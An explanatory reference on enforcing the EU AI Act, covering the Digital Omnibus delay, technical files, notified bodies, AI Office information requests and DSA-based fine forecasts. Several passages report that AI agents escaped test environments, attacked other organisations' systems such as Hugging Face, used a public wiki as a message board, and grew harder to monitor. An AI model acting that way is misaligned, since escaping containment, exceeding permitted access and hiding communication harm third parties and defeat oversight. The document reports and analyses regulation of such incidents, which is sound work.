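The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025, according to the law firm Cooley. Accounts differ on when the change became law because they refer to different steps. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) dates Parliament's vote to 16 June. The Council approved the text on 29 June, and the two institutions signed it on 8 July, which is the regulation's official date. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied.

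The law postponed the first three sections of the AI Act's chapter on high-risk systems. These sections set out which systems are high-risk, the requirements for them, including the technical file, and the duties of providers, importers and deployers. The delay is sixteen months for Annex III uses and twelve months for regulated products. The Article 83 procedure for missing paperwork is in a chapter that already applies, but authorities have almost nothing to use it on until the postponed sections take effect.

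Parliament and Council gave three reasons for the delay: standards were late, member states were slow to set up their authorities and assessment systems, and compliance was costing more than expected. According to Cooley, the result was real legal uncertainty about how companies could demonstrate conformity.

The Commission wanted the rules to start once it confirmed that standards and other support were available, with the present dates only as the latest possible start. Parliament and Council preferred fixed dates. Companies can plan around them, but the rules will start even if the standards are not ready.

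### Systems sold before the deadline

High-risk systems already on sale are exempt until their design changes significantly. The Omnibus clarified that this exemption covers the type and model, so one copy sold in time exempts later copies too. If Cadrille sells a new version of Tamis to one customer in November 2027, it can keep selling that version to other private employers for years without an Annex IV file.

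The MDR's transition is stricter than the AI Act's. A device with an old certificate can stay on sale only if its manufacturer applied to a notified body by a set date, and the extra time ends in 2027 or 2028. The AI Act requires no application, and its exemption has no end date for private customers. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, so Cadrille would need a file by then to keep a city council as a customer.

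Much depends on what counts as a significant change. The AI Act's recitals treat it as essentially the same as a "substantial modification", which is roughly a change that the provider didn't plan for in its first conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A system from before the deadline never had a conformity assessment, so there is no plan to compare the change with. Using Tamis to decide on dismissals as well as hiring would clearly count, while correcting a spelling mistake in a menu would not. Retraining Tamis on new applications is harder to classify, and software companies often make changes of that kind.

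A provider claiming the exemption will need to prove when it first sold the version and what it has changed since. Good release records would be enough, but providers outside the high-risk rules aren't required to keep them.

### Who will read the technical file?

| System | Example | Who checks it before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, except biometrics | Tamis | The provider alone |
| Biometrics, with harmonised standards applied in full | Face recognition at a stadium | The provider alone, or a notified body if it prefers |
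| Biometrics, without such standards | The same system today | A notified body |
| Biometrics for police, immigration or asylum authorities, where an outside check is needed | Face recognition for police | The market surveillance authority |
| AI in most products with their own EU safety law | Fissura | Whoever the product law requires |

The biometrics rules cover remote identification, sorting people into categories, and emotion recognition. A provider can assess such a system itself only if it follows harmonised standards, or common specifications that the Commission may adopt instead. Neither yet covers all the requirements for high-risk systems. If the rules had applied from August 2026, every new biometric system would have needed assessment by a notified body while the EU was still setting up the framework for designating those bodies.

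Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid review by a notified body if it follows harmonised standards for the product. When the product contains high-risk AI, to use this option the manufacturer must also follow AI standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements. If the AI standards are late, manufacturers could therefore need a notified body even where the product rules alone wouldn't require one.

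After a system is sold, the authority that reads its technical file depends on the sector. National financial supervisors will normally check banks' credit scoring systems. For AI in policing, migration and the courts, member states must choose their data protection authorities or others that meet similar conditions of independence. Some data protection authorities with GDPR backlogs will therefore receive technical files as well.

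### What the Omnibus did with medical devices and machinery

Medical devices stay in Section A of Annex I, the list of product laws that apply together with the AI Act. The notified body that reads Fissura's file under the MDR will also have to check that file against the AI Act's requirements for risk management, data, accuracy and human oversight. Radelle can include the AI Act's quality procedures in its existing quality system.

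Machinery moved to Section B, where the AI Act mostly doesn't apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Makers of factory robots will follow that one law, while makers of surgical robots must follow both the MDR and the AI Act. In December 2025 the Commission proposed an MDR revision that would move medical devices to Section B too, but Parliament and governments are still negotiating it.

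If Radelle sells the first copy of Fissura before 2 August 2028, it won't need to meet the AI Act's high-risk rules until it changes the design significantly. Notified bodies most often take 13 to 18 months from contract to certificate, and sometimes longer. At that pace, a contract signed in April 2027 would lead to a certificate between May and October 2028. A few months' delay could therefore mean that the same file must also meet the AI Act's requirements.

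Notified bodies already designated under a product law may assess the AI requirements for now, if their existing designation shows that they meet certain conditions on independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The article sets only this application deadline, but a recital describes this power to assess as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026. If the power does lapse, a body still waiting for its AI Act designation in August 2028 couldn't check the AI part of Fissura's file when that check becomes compulsory.

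### How ready are the authorities?

Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025. Seven months later, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission who their single point of contact was, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by Yicai. More have probably done so since, but Denmark's position in August shows that the gap remained after Article 50 began to apply. A country without a contact point also lacks the channel for sending requests to the AI Office.

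Poland has moved further. Its digital ministry's AI office began work on 28 October 2026, with powers to inspect companies, order them to correct breaches or stop using a system, and impose fines. Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA, opened in 2024, so 凤凰网's description of the Polish office as the first national AI enforcement body in the EU is doubtful. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that member states shared their experiences of market surveillance and enforcing the bans at the AI Board's meeting on 18 November. So some countries have started this work, though the newsletter's summary doesn't include any case numbers.

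It's unclear how many notified bodies have been designated under the AI Act. Countries have had the list of codes that defines which types of AI a body may assess only since July, when the Omnibus supplied it. The Omnibus also lets a body submit a single application for the AI Act and a product law, where the product law provides for this, which should save time. The MDR is a discouraging precedent, since only 36 bodies had been designated under it by October 2022, more than five years after it became law.

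Standards are the furthest behind. The European Parliament's research service counted one published standard by October 2026, on quality management, which concerns how a provider runs its business. The standards an authority would use to judge the technical file, on subjects such as risk management, data quality and accuracy, were still in preparation. Once a standard is published, the Commission must still cite it in the Official Journal.

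Other aids arrive close to the deadlines:

| Aid | Due | Time before the rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| Template for the fundamental rights assessment | Draft, open for comments until 15 January 2027 | Not yet known |
| Guidelines on combining AI rules with product rules | 1 August 2027 | 12 months |
| Commission decisions on overlapping product rules | 2 August 2027 | 12 months |
| Guidance and template for the post-sale monitoring plan | 2 September 2027 | 3 months |

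The monitoring plan is one of the nine elements of the technical file. A provider that waits for the template will have only three months to write the plan. Cadrille may have to finish the rest of its file without knowing exactly what the Commission expects in the plan.

### Did the delay only buy time?

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the law scholar Raposo (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU has only gained itself time. She objects to the burden on companies, not to the public's longer wait for protection. She considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive, and the Omnibus left most of them in place, so that burden will be much the same in 2027.

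The case for waiting is strongest where someone outside the company must approve a product. Without standards, every provider of biometric systems would need a notified body, and too few of these bodies would be ready. This would probably create a queue like the one under the MDR, where the EU extended the deadline anyway.

The argument that duties can't be checked without standards is weaker for systems like Tamis, which no outsider checks before sale. If providers have no standard to cite, Annex IV requires them to describe their own solutions. The GDPR has never had harmonised standards for impact assessments, yet the Italian data protection authority established that Luka's was undated and that OpenAI's came twelve weeks after launch. An authority could likewise have asked Cadrille in 2026 whether it had a file and when the file was written. The authority would have struggled to judge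 whether the accuracy figures in the file were good enough, and authorities in different countries might have disagreed.

Extra time helps only if companies and officials use it, and experience under the MDR suggests that many companies will wait. Applications to notified bodies jumped around the May 2024 deadline, and many manufacturers then postponed sending their files. AI providers have another reason to wait, because a system launched before the deadline may not need a file.

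The dates are fixed but could be postponed again. The Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to publication. At that speed, the Commission would have to propose a further delay to the Annex III rules by about April 2027, before most of the promised guidance is due.

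## What has the AI Office done with its powers over general-purpose models?

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. By early December it had announced no fines or formal cases against model providers. According to press reports, OpenAI and Anthropic could soon face the first ones.

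| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines |
| 24 August 2026 | The AI Office sends its first requests for information |
| 14 October 2026 | Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic become public |
| November 2026 | The press reports further questions to both companies |
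| 4 December 2026 | Bloomberg reports that formal cases may open in December or January |
| 2 August 2027 | Models released before August 2025 must comply |

### A year without fines

During the first year, the duties applied but the Commission couldn't enforce them. Providers had to tell the Commission when they knew they were developing one of the most advanced models, and the AI Office discussed their risk assessments with them in what it calls technical compliance dialogues. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler describes the approach in that period as very cooperative. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, so the account is first-hand but from one side.

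In March 2026, an AI Office official said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming but larger ones hesitated to share information (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). The official's complaint also covered the mandatory training-data summary.

### The two strands of the August requests

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the requests in an interview for Euractiv's article *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The AI Office sent the first set of requests to some developers of the most advanced models, asking how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, including by physical means. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

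The second strand concerned copyright and went to more than 30 companies. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that hadn't published the training-data summary or hadn't answered its informal questions about copyright. This was close to a sweep for a missing document, and no known GDPR documentation case began with one. Developers must publish the summary, so the AI Office could see who hadn't done so without opening an investigation.

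Reports conflict on who received which questions. GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* gives the impression that all 30 companies were asked about security as well as copyright. The headline of Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) links the requests to the summer's safety incidents, which had nothing to do with the copyright questions. Mätzler describes one kind of request, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk. If that is right, a reporter could count the same letters as one group or as two, which may explain the confusion.

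It's also unclear whether the best-known companies received requests in the first round. Virkkunen said some providers received none because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites an Agence Europe report that the requests went mainly to firms not yet in informal contact with the AI Office. The Commission didn't say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one. Neither company immediately answered when Euractiv asked, nor did Google, Meta or Mistral.

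### How complete are the training-data summaries?

No published study seems to have measured how many providers have failed to publish a required summary. The best evidence is the requests and Euractiv's reporting that many developers had supplied only sketchy information or none at all. The number of recipients, 30 or more, isn't a count of missing summaries, because some of them may have published a summary and ignored the copyright questions. There is also no public list of all the providers who owe a summary.

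A missing summary isn't always a breach, because models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu. A company that hasn't published a summary for a 2024 model may be within its rights, but it is in breach if the model was released in 2026.

The Commission's template, which drew on a consultation with over 430 responses, sets out what each training-data summary must contain, so a researcher could fairly easily collect the summaries and count the empty fields. Accuracy is much harder to check. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the summaries are partly meant to help copyright holders exercise their rights, but a novelist reading one can't tell whether the company has left out a collection of pirated books. The AI Office could find out by demanding the internal model file and comparing it with the summary.

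### Questions about safety incidents

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. On 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could recall a model.

A month later Virkkunen confirmed that the AI Office had sent requests for information about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified the recipients as OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises that report, the AI Office wrote to them after deciding that the documents they had supplied voluntarily were insufficient.

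In November the Commission asked both companies for more information, as Uuk notes in a summary of a report by the news outlet Rapporteur. It asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

It is unclear whether the companies received two or three sets of questions. The subjects Virkkunen listed in October match those of the August strand on security, so the October news may concern letters that were already weeks old. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, dates the requests to October but describes them much as Rapporteur described the November questions.

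Stanciuc also cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December, in which people familiar with the matter said the Commission was preparing formal investigations into both companies. The investigations could open that month or slip to January, they said. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Both accounts can be true, since officials can prepare a case while they assess replies.

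Incident reporting may become a separate enforcement issue. Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must document serious incidents and report them without undue delay. OpenAI notified the EU of its agent's attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and later filed a report about agents that had used a wiki in Graz as a message board. Cornelißen points out that Regnier wouldn't say when the second report arrived, and that OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about the matter for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly. Late reporting was one of the two faults for which Ireland fined Twitter under the GDPR.

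### From a simple request to a fine

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* counts these powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. The Commission presents them as a reserve. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls the compliance dialogues its first tool of choice, with the formal powers for cases where talking isn't enough. Most of the steps have conditions:

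| Step | Condition | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance dialogue | None | Since 2025 |
| Request for information | The information must be necessary for assessing compliance | Since 24 August 2026 |
| Evaluation of the model | Consultation of the AI Board, and either insufficient information or a systemic risk to investigate | None announced |
| Interim measures | Urgency, and an apparent infringement | None announced |
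| Request for measures | Depends on the measure | None announced |
| Formal proceedings | None | Reportedly in preparation |
| Fine | Preliminary findings and a chance to reply | None |

The first letters were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. Companies may ignore a simple request about an AI system that the AI Office supervises, such as the ChatGPT product.

The rules for models contain no such exemption. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the provider "shall supply the information requested", and the Commission can fine one that doesn't. Euractiv describes a more lenient practice: the Commission follows an unanswered request with another, and the company risks a fine only if it ignores that one too. A provider that ignores a first, "simple" request therefore probably won't be fined before the second, but that depends on the AI Office choosing to wait.

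If a provider's answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model. To get access, it must issue a formal decision that sets a deadline. The access can cover everything the provider's own employees can use, including the servers that host the model. The European Commission's procedural rules let the Office set minimum connection speeds, so a provider can't comply by offering a connection too slow for serious testing. The Office may hire outside experts, but it must consider whether they had contracts with the provider in the previous 12 months. That could exclude some of the best-qualified people, because few organisations test frontier models without working with the companies that make them.

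Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the procedure is much shorter for a missing document than for a dangerous model. The Commission can tell a provider to publish its missing summary or complete its model file without testing the model. Before it can demand that a provider reduce a systemic risk, it must evaluate the model and find a "serious and substantiated concern". The provider can avoid such a demand by offering commitments, which the Commission may make binding.

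The exception is an emergency. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the law, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens a case or completes an evaluation.

The formal proceedings that Bloomberg expects would start the procedure that can end in a fine. They wouldn't give the Commission new investigative powers, since it can already demand documents and test models, but they would require it to reach a conclusion. If it finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the case by a decision, and it can reopen the case if the provider gave it misleading information. If the case began with a complaint from a firm that builds on the model, such as Cadrille, the Commission must give that firm a chance to comment before closing it. The AI Office has opened a reporting channel for such firms.

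After the Commission sends its preliminary findings, the provider can see the evidence and reply in up to 50 pages, excluding annexes. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine on appeal.

Waiting gives a provider little protection from a fine. The Commission has five years from the infringement to impose one, and each request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. For a continuing breach, the period begins only when the breach ends, which for a missing summary would normally be the day the provider publishes it.

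### What signing the code of practice changes

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. It is separate from the 2026 code on marking AI-generated content. The Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed it. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, and xAI said it would sign only the safety and security chapter.

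A signatory can use the code to show that it complies with Articles 53 and 55. A provider that hasn't signed must show this by other means. The European Commission must also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. The Act doesn't specify how much they should affect the amount, but a company that signed the code and then ignored it would probably not get a lower fine.

Signatories also give up some control over when the AI Office sees their documentation. Under the safety chapter, they commit to write a safety framework and to send the AI Office a report on each of their most advanced models, so the AI Office has documents to ask about before anything goes wrong.

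Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that these documents tell the AI Office too little, because the code leaves providers to define what is relevant and how to describe it. For example, OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-6 Astra explains that when the model refused a dangerous task in a test of its abilities, OpenAI counted it as having completed the task, on the assumption that it could have. This is cautious, but another company could count refusals as failures, and their results wouldn't be comparable. Martino Lena wants the AI Office to publish a list of where providers make such judgments and require them to explain each choice.

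The criticism seems right about comparability, but it is weaker on what the AI Office can find out, because Article 91 lets the office request any additional information it needs to assess compliance. For example, the office can ask OpenAI how it counted refusals, though its staff would have to think to ask.

### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during testing?

*AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers the summer's incidents. Both incidents occurred during tests, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. On the view that this exemption applies, a company testing an unreleased model has no duties under the Act, however badly the test goes. It may still be liable under other laws, such as those against hacking.

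Bloomberg's sources pointed to a different argument, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 of the Act gives this some support, because it requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks that stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. If every event before release were exempt, the word "development" would have little effect.

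The strength of the lawyers' objection depends largely on whether the models were already on sale. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of the two OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face was Sol, OpenAI's flagship. If Sol was available in the EU by then, the exemption for activity before release shouldn't cover it, even though the attack happened in a test. The objection is much stronger for a model that nobody outside the company could use.

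OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack under the AI Act, according to Euractiv. This doesn't settle whether the Act required a report, because a careful company might report an incident without accepting that it had to.

A second difficulty is that the attack on Hugging Face took place in July, when the duties applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines. The procedural rules let the Commission fine conduct from the previous five years and make no exception for that first year. But EU law generally forbids retroactive penalties, so OpenAI would have a good argument against a fine for the attack itself. Its argument would be much weaker if the Commission fined it for a breach that continued after 2 August, or for a misleading answer to a request sent after that date. A charge about the answers might also avoid part of the dispute over testing, because a provider that sells models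 in the EU must answer questions about its compliance.

### Thirty-six people

Days before the powers took effect, Stan reported that the AI Office's evaluation unit, which would have to test models from several of the world's richest companies, had 36 staff. If each case needed six people, two cases would occupy a third of the unit.

The Commission says the AI Office built the structures and skills it needed before August 2026, but it gives no staff numbers, which leaves the criticism largely unanswered. The AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, and it can bring in independent experts. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was already testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September, so the 36 don't have to supply all the expertise themselves.

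In November, three civil society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell complained in an open letter to EU leaders that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify such claims, for example about computing power and evaluation results. They also want the Commission to follow its requests with the full range of steps, up to fines and removal from the market. According to Martino Lena, Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the laboratories.

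Staff numbers matter less for enforcing the copyright duties. One official with the template can see that a summary of training data is missing or half empty, and the Commission doesn't need to test the model before requiring the provider to publish a complete one. But to judge whether a laboratory's account of an escaped agent is complete, the AI Office needs people who could have run the test themselves.

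## When will the AI Act's documentation duties bite, and on whom?

The developers of the most advanced AI models will probably be the first to be fined for poor documents. The Commission may open cases against OpenAI and Anthropic this winter, and at its usual speed a fine would follow between August 2028 and May 2029. Companies that assess their own high-risk systems, such as Cadrille, are unlikely to be fined over a technical file before 2029. Makers of AI medical devices will face longer waits for certificates rather than fines, if the AI Act still applies to them directly by then.

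These forecasts are based on how quickly authorities enforced older laws, so their reliability depends on how closely the old duties resemble the new ones.

### Which older law fits which duty

| AI Act duty | Closest precedent | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Technical file for self-assessed systems, such as Tamis | GDPR records and DPIAs | National authorities enforce it, and no outsider reads it before sale |
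| Notices and impact assessments by deployers | GDPR privacy notices and DPIAs | The same organisations write them, often about the same software |
| Technical file for AI in medical devices | MDR technical file | The same notified body reads the whole file |
| Technical file for biometric systems without harmonised standards | MDR technical file | The supplier can't sell without a certificate |
| Model file, safety reports and training-data summary | Risk reports under the Digital Services Act | The Commission enforces the duty against a small number of firms |

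The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. The Commission supervises the largest services, which at least 10% of the EU's population uses each month, and national authorities supervise the rest. The largest services must assess and reduce the risks they create, such as the spread of illegal content.

*Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) describes how the Commission pursues a case against a company under that act. The Commission requests information, opens an investigation, issues preliminary findings and then takes a final decision, which can include a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The company can avoid the fine by offering binding commitments before the final decision. The Commission follows almost the same steps under the AI Act's procedure for general-purpose models.

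The comparison is weaker on evidence, because anyone can open an account on a social network and see what it shows, but outsiders can't watch an AI company test an unreleased model.

### The case against X

X, formerly Twitter, was the first company to face formal proceedings under the DSA. According to Slaughter and May's *EU opens proceedings against X for possible breaches of the DSA* (2023), the strictest rules had applied to it since 25 August 2023. The Commission sent its first request for information on 12 October and opened the case on 18 December.

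CDE Almería's *Commission opens formal proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act* reports that the Commission relied on X's risk assessment, its transparency report and its answers to the Commission's request for information. The DSA had made X write much of the evidence before the proceedings began. The AI Act does the same to developers of the most advanced models, who must keep documentation on their models and report serious incidents.

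The proceedings covered risk management, content moderation, deceptive design, advertising transparency and researchers' access to data. The Commission sent its preliminary findings in July 2024. In January 2025 it ordered X to preserve documents and demanded more information by binding decision.

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) describes two of the breaches: X's paid blue tick misled users about who was behind an account, and its advertising archive was unreliable and not transparent enough. The third breach was obstructing researchers who wanted public data. The fine didn't cover risk management or content moderation, where breaches are probably hardest to prove.

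After the fine, X had 60 working days to explain what it would do about the blue tick and 90 to fix the other two problems, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. The Commission accepted X's action plan on 15 July 2026, 33 months after the first request.

### Temu, AliExpress and the companies that weren't fined

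The European Commission publishes a dated list of its DSA enforcement steps, which ran to 24 July 2026 in its latest version. By then it had fined three companies:

| Company | Case opened | Months to preliminary findings | Further months to the fine | Total months | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | December 2023 | 6.8 | 16.8 | 23.6 | €120 million |
| Temu | October 2024 | 8.9 | 10.0 | 18.9 | €200 million |
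| AliExpress | March 2024 | 15.1 | 13.1 | 28.2 | €550 million |

The Temu case is more relevant to documentation than the X case because Temu was fined only for a poor risk assessment. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu's 2024 report relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own site. The Commission had an independent organisation buy products on Temu, and a very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests. It then compared these results with Temu's report.

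Temu's fine is the closest any EU authority has come to a large fine for documentation alone. One could object that the duty is to assess the risk, and that the written report was only proof that Temu hadn't done so properly. The fine was more than 400 times the €450,000 Twitter paid for a late breach report and a poor breach record.

The European Commission fined AliExpress, also Chinese-owned, for assessing risks poorly and doing too little about them, according to its *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). PPC Land's *EU fines AliExpress 550 million euros over unsafe product failures* adds that the Commission counted the DSA's newness in the company's favour. OpenAI and Anthropic could make the same argument about the AI Act, although its duties for models had applied for a year before the Commission could fine anyone.

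Other cases have been slower or have ended differently. The Commission opened its case against Meta in April 2024 and reached preliminary findings on scam advertisements 31 months later, on 3 December 2026. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes a risk that stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual risk reports.

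TikTok has settled twice. In April 2024 the Commission opened a case about the TikTok Lite app and said it intended to impose interim measures. TikTok suspended the disputed functions within two days, and the case ended in binding commitments after three and a half months. The Italian bans on chatbots worked similarly, with providers changing their services under the threat of losing the market, long before any fine.

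The list also gives a rough idea of how often requests for information lead to fines. Of the eighteen providers that had received at least one by July 2026, ten later faced formal proceedings, and three of those ten had been fined. A request on its own is therefore a weak sign that a fine is coming.

### From legal power to the first fine

| Months after enforcement began | GDPR | DSA | AI Act rules for models |
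|---|---|---|---|
| First known request for information | Not public | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| First formal case | Under 4 | 3.8 | None in the first 4 |
| First fine | 4 | 27.3 | None yet |
| First fine that included a poor risk assessment | 15 | 33.1 | None yet |

The GDPR figures come from the Austrian betting shop fined in September 2018 and the Swedish school fined over facial recognition in August 2019. The DSA figures come from X and, in the last row, Temu, and are counted from 25 August 2023. No comparable intervals are available for the MDR, because governments don't have to publish their fines. The available figure is the 13 to 18 months that notified bodies most often take from contract to certificate.

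Adding these intervals to the AI Act's starting dates gives the following:

| Event | Interval | Starting date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First formal case against a model provider | 3.8 months (DSA) | 2 August 2026 | Late November 2026 |
| First fine on a model provider | 27.3 months (DSA) | 2 August 2026 | November 2028 |
| First fine on a model provider over a poor risk assessment | 33.1 months (DSA) | 2 August 2026 | May 2029 |
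| First fine under the rules for Annex III systems | 4 months (GDPR) | 2 December 2027 | April 2028 |
| First such fine that includes a poor document | 15 months (GDPR) | 2 December 2027 | March 2029 |
| First such fine over a missing document alone | 24 months (GDPR) | 2 December 2027 | December 2029 |

The 24 months in the last row end with Finland's fine on the water company Kymen Vesi. The database entry for that fine cites only the DPIA duty.

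The first date has passed without a case. If Bloomberg's sources are right that proceedings will open in December or January, the Commission is a few weeks behind its DSA pace. If it opens a case in mid-January 2027, the fine would come in August 2028 at the pace of the Temu case, in early January 2029 at the pace of X's and in May 2029 at the pace of AliExpress's. Counting from the start of the Commission's powers instead gives November 2028, in the middle of that range.

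Enforcement of the AI Act's documentation duties will probably start later than the GDPR's timeline suggests. Data protection authorities had decades of practice with older laws when the GDPR began, whereas some countries are still setting up their AI authorities. Any system sold before December 2027 is also exempt until its design changes significantly, so authorities will have few files to request in the first year.

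### A forecast for six groups

The periods and probabilities below are this reference's own estimates. Each probability is the chance that the sanction will be public by the end of the period. The last column gives an event that would show the reasoning was wrong.

| Group | Likely first sanction | Period | Probability | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model developers | Fine over a poor risk assessment, a late incident report or a misleading answer | August 2028 to May 2029 | 45% | A fine before August 2028, or cases that all end in commitments |
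| Smaller model providers without a training-data summary | Fine for ignoring repeated requests | July 2028 to June 2029 | 30% | A fine on a provider that published its summary after the first reminder |
| Self-assessing makers of hiring, credit and education tools | Order to produce the missing file by a deadline | April 2028 to March 2029 | 40% | A sweep that finds many missing files without any complaint |
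| Makers of AI medical devices | Certificate delayed because of the AI part of the file | August 2028 to December 2029 | 40% | A national fine over the AI part before notified bodies report delays |
| Biometric suppliers | No certificate, so no sale of new systems | December 2027 to December 2028 | 45% | Several certified biometric systems by December 2027 |
| Deployers, including public bodies | Fine or order over a missing notice | January to December 2027 | 60% | A first sanction over an internal document instead |

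### Frontier model developers

A formal case against at least one frontier developer looks very likely to open by the end of June 2027, with a probability of about 90%. A fine by May 2029 is much less certain, at about 45%. Of the five DSA cases that had reached an outcome by July 2026, three ended in fines and two in commitments from TikTok. Multiplying the 90% chance that a case opens by a 60% chance that it then ends in a fine and a 75% chance that the fine comes by May 2029 gives about 40%. Having two companies under scrutiny raises the estimate to 45%.

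The Commission has also signalled that it would rather talk. In *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*, an official told Tech Policy Press that the AI Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with providers. If lawyers still disagree about whether the Act covers incidents during testing, commitments would suit both sides, because neither would risk losing that argument in court.

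If there is a fine, the Temu case suggests how the Commission might justify it. The Commission could compare a developer's risk report with what happened when the company's agents broke out of their test environments. A report that discussed escapes only in general terms, when the developer already had evidence of its own, would have the same defect as Temu's. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) advises providers to keep their documents complete, up to date and consistent with each other. This is sensible because the AI Office can now compare the documents that companies sent voluntarily with their incident reports and several sets of answers.

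The Commission could also keep a model off the market well before any fine. The AI Act lets it order interim measures itself in urgent cases, whereas a ban under the DSA requires a court's involvement and something close to a refusal to remove illegal content. The chance that the Commission orders interim measures under the AI Act by the end of 2027 is perhaps one in ten, and depends almost entirely on whether there is another serious incident.

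In August 2026 the Commission designated OpenAI's ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the DSA. X's strictest duties began four months after its designation, so ChatGPT's should begin this month. OpenAI will then owe a DSA risk assessment too, and the maximum fine for a poor one is 6% of turnover, twice the AI Act's maximum for model providers. OpenAI's first EU fine over a document could easily come under the DSA rather than the AI Act.

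### Smaller providers without a training-data summary

Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the August requests reached firms in the US, Europe and Asia. Most firms required to publish a summary will probably do so and hear nothing more.

The Commission won't check summaries work by work, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. It can act on complaints, or on alerts from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts. A company whose summary looks complete but leaves out a collection of pirated books is therefore fairly safe unless someone complains. Companies that publish nothing and don't answer the Commission face most of the risk.

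A missing summary is easy to prove, but a fine may still be slow to follow. Ireland took 23 months over the Twitter case, which was only about reporting and records. If the Commission opened a case in July 2027, a fine 19 to 23 months later would come between February and June 2029. The period in the table starts earlier because a case about an obvious breach could move faster.

The 30% estimate is based on a 60% chance that at least one company still ignores the Commission after a second request, a 65% chance that the Commission then pursues the case to a fine, and a 75% chance that it finishes by June 2029. The 60% figure is a guess, and it would rise after 2 August 2027, when models released before August 2025 must also have summaries.

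Companies with no office in the EU are the most likely to ignore a request. They are also the hardest to collect fines from, as Clearview's unpaid fines show. An order restricting their model in the EU would matter more to them than a fine.

### Makers of hiring, credit and education tools

The most likely first sanction for a company like Cadrille is an order under Article 83 to produce its missing file by a set date. If the Act's deadline holds (75% likely), there is about a 55% chance that a national authority publishes such an order by March 2029, or 40% overall. The chance of a published fine that cites a missing or poor technical file by the end of 2029 is lower, at about one in three.

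The first cases will probably concern hiring tools, because rejected applicants have a reason to complain and trade unions can help them. National financial supervisors will check banks' credit-scoring systems. They already inspect banks without waiting for complaints, so they are the authorities most likely to find a missing file by asking for it.

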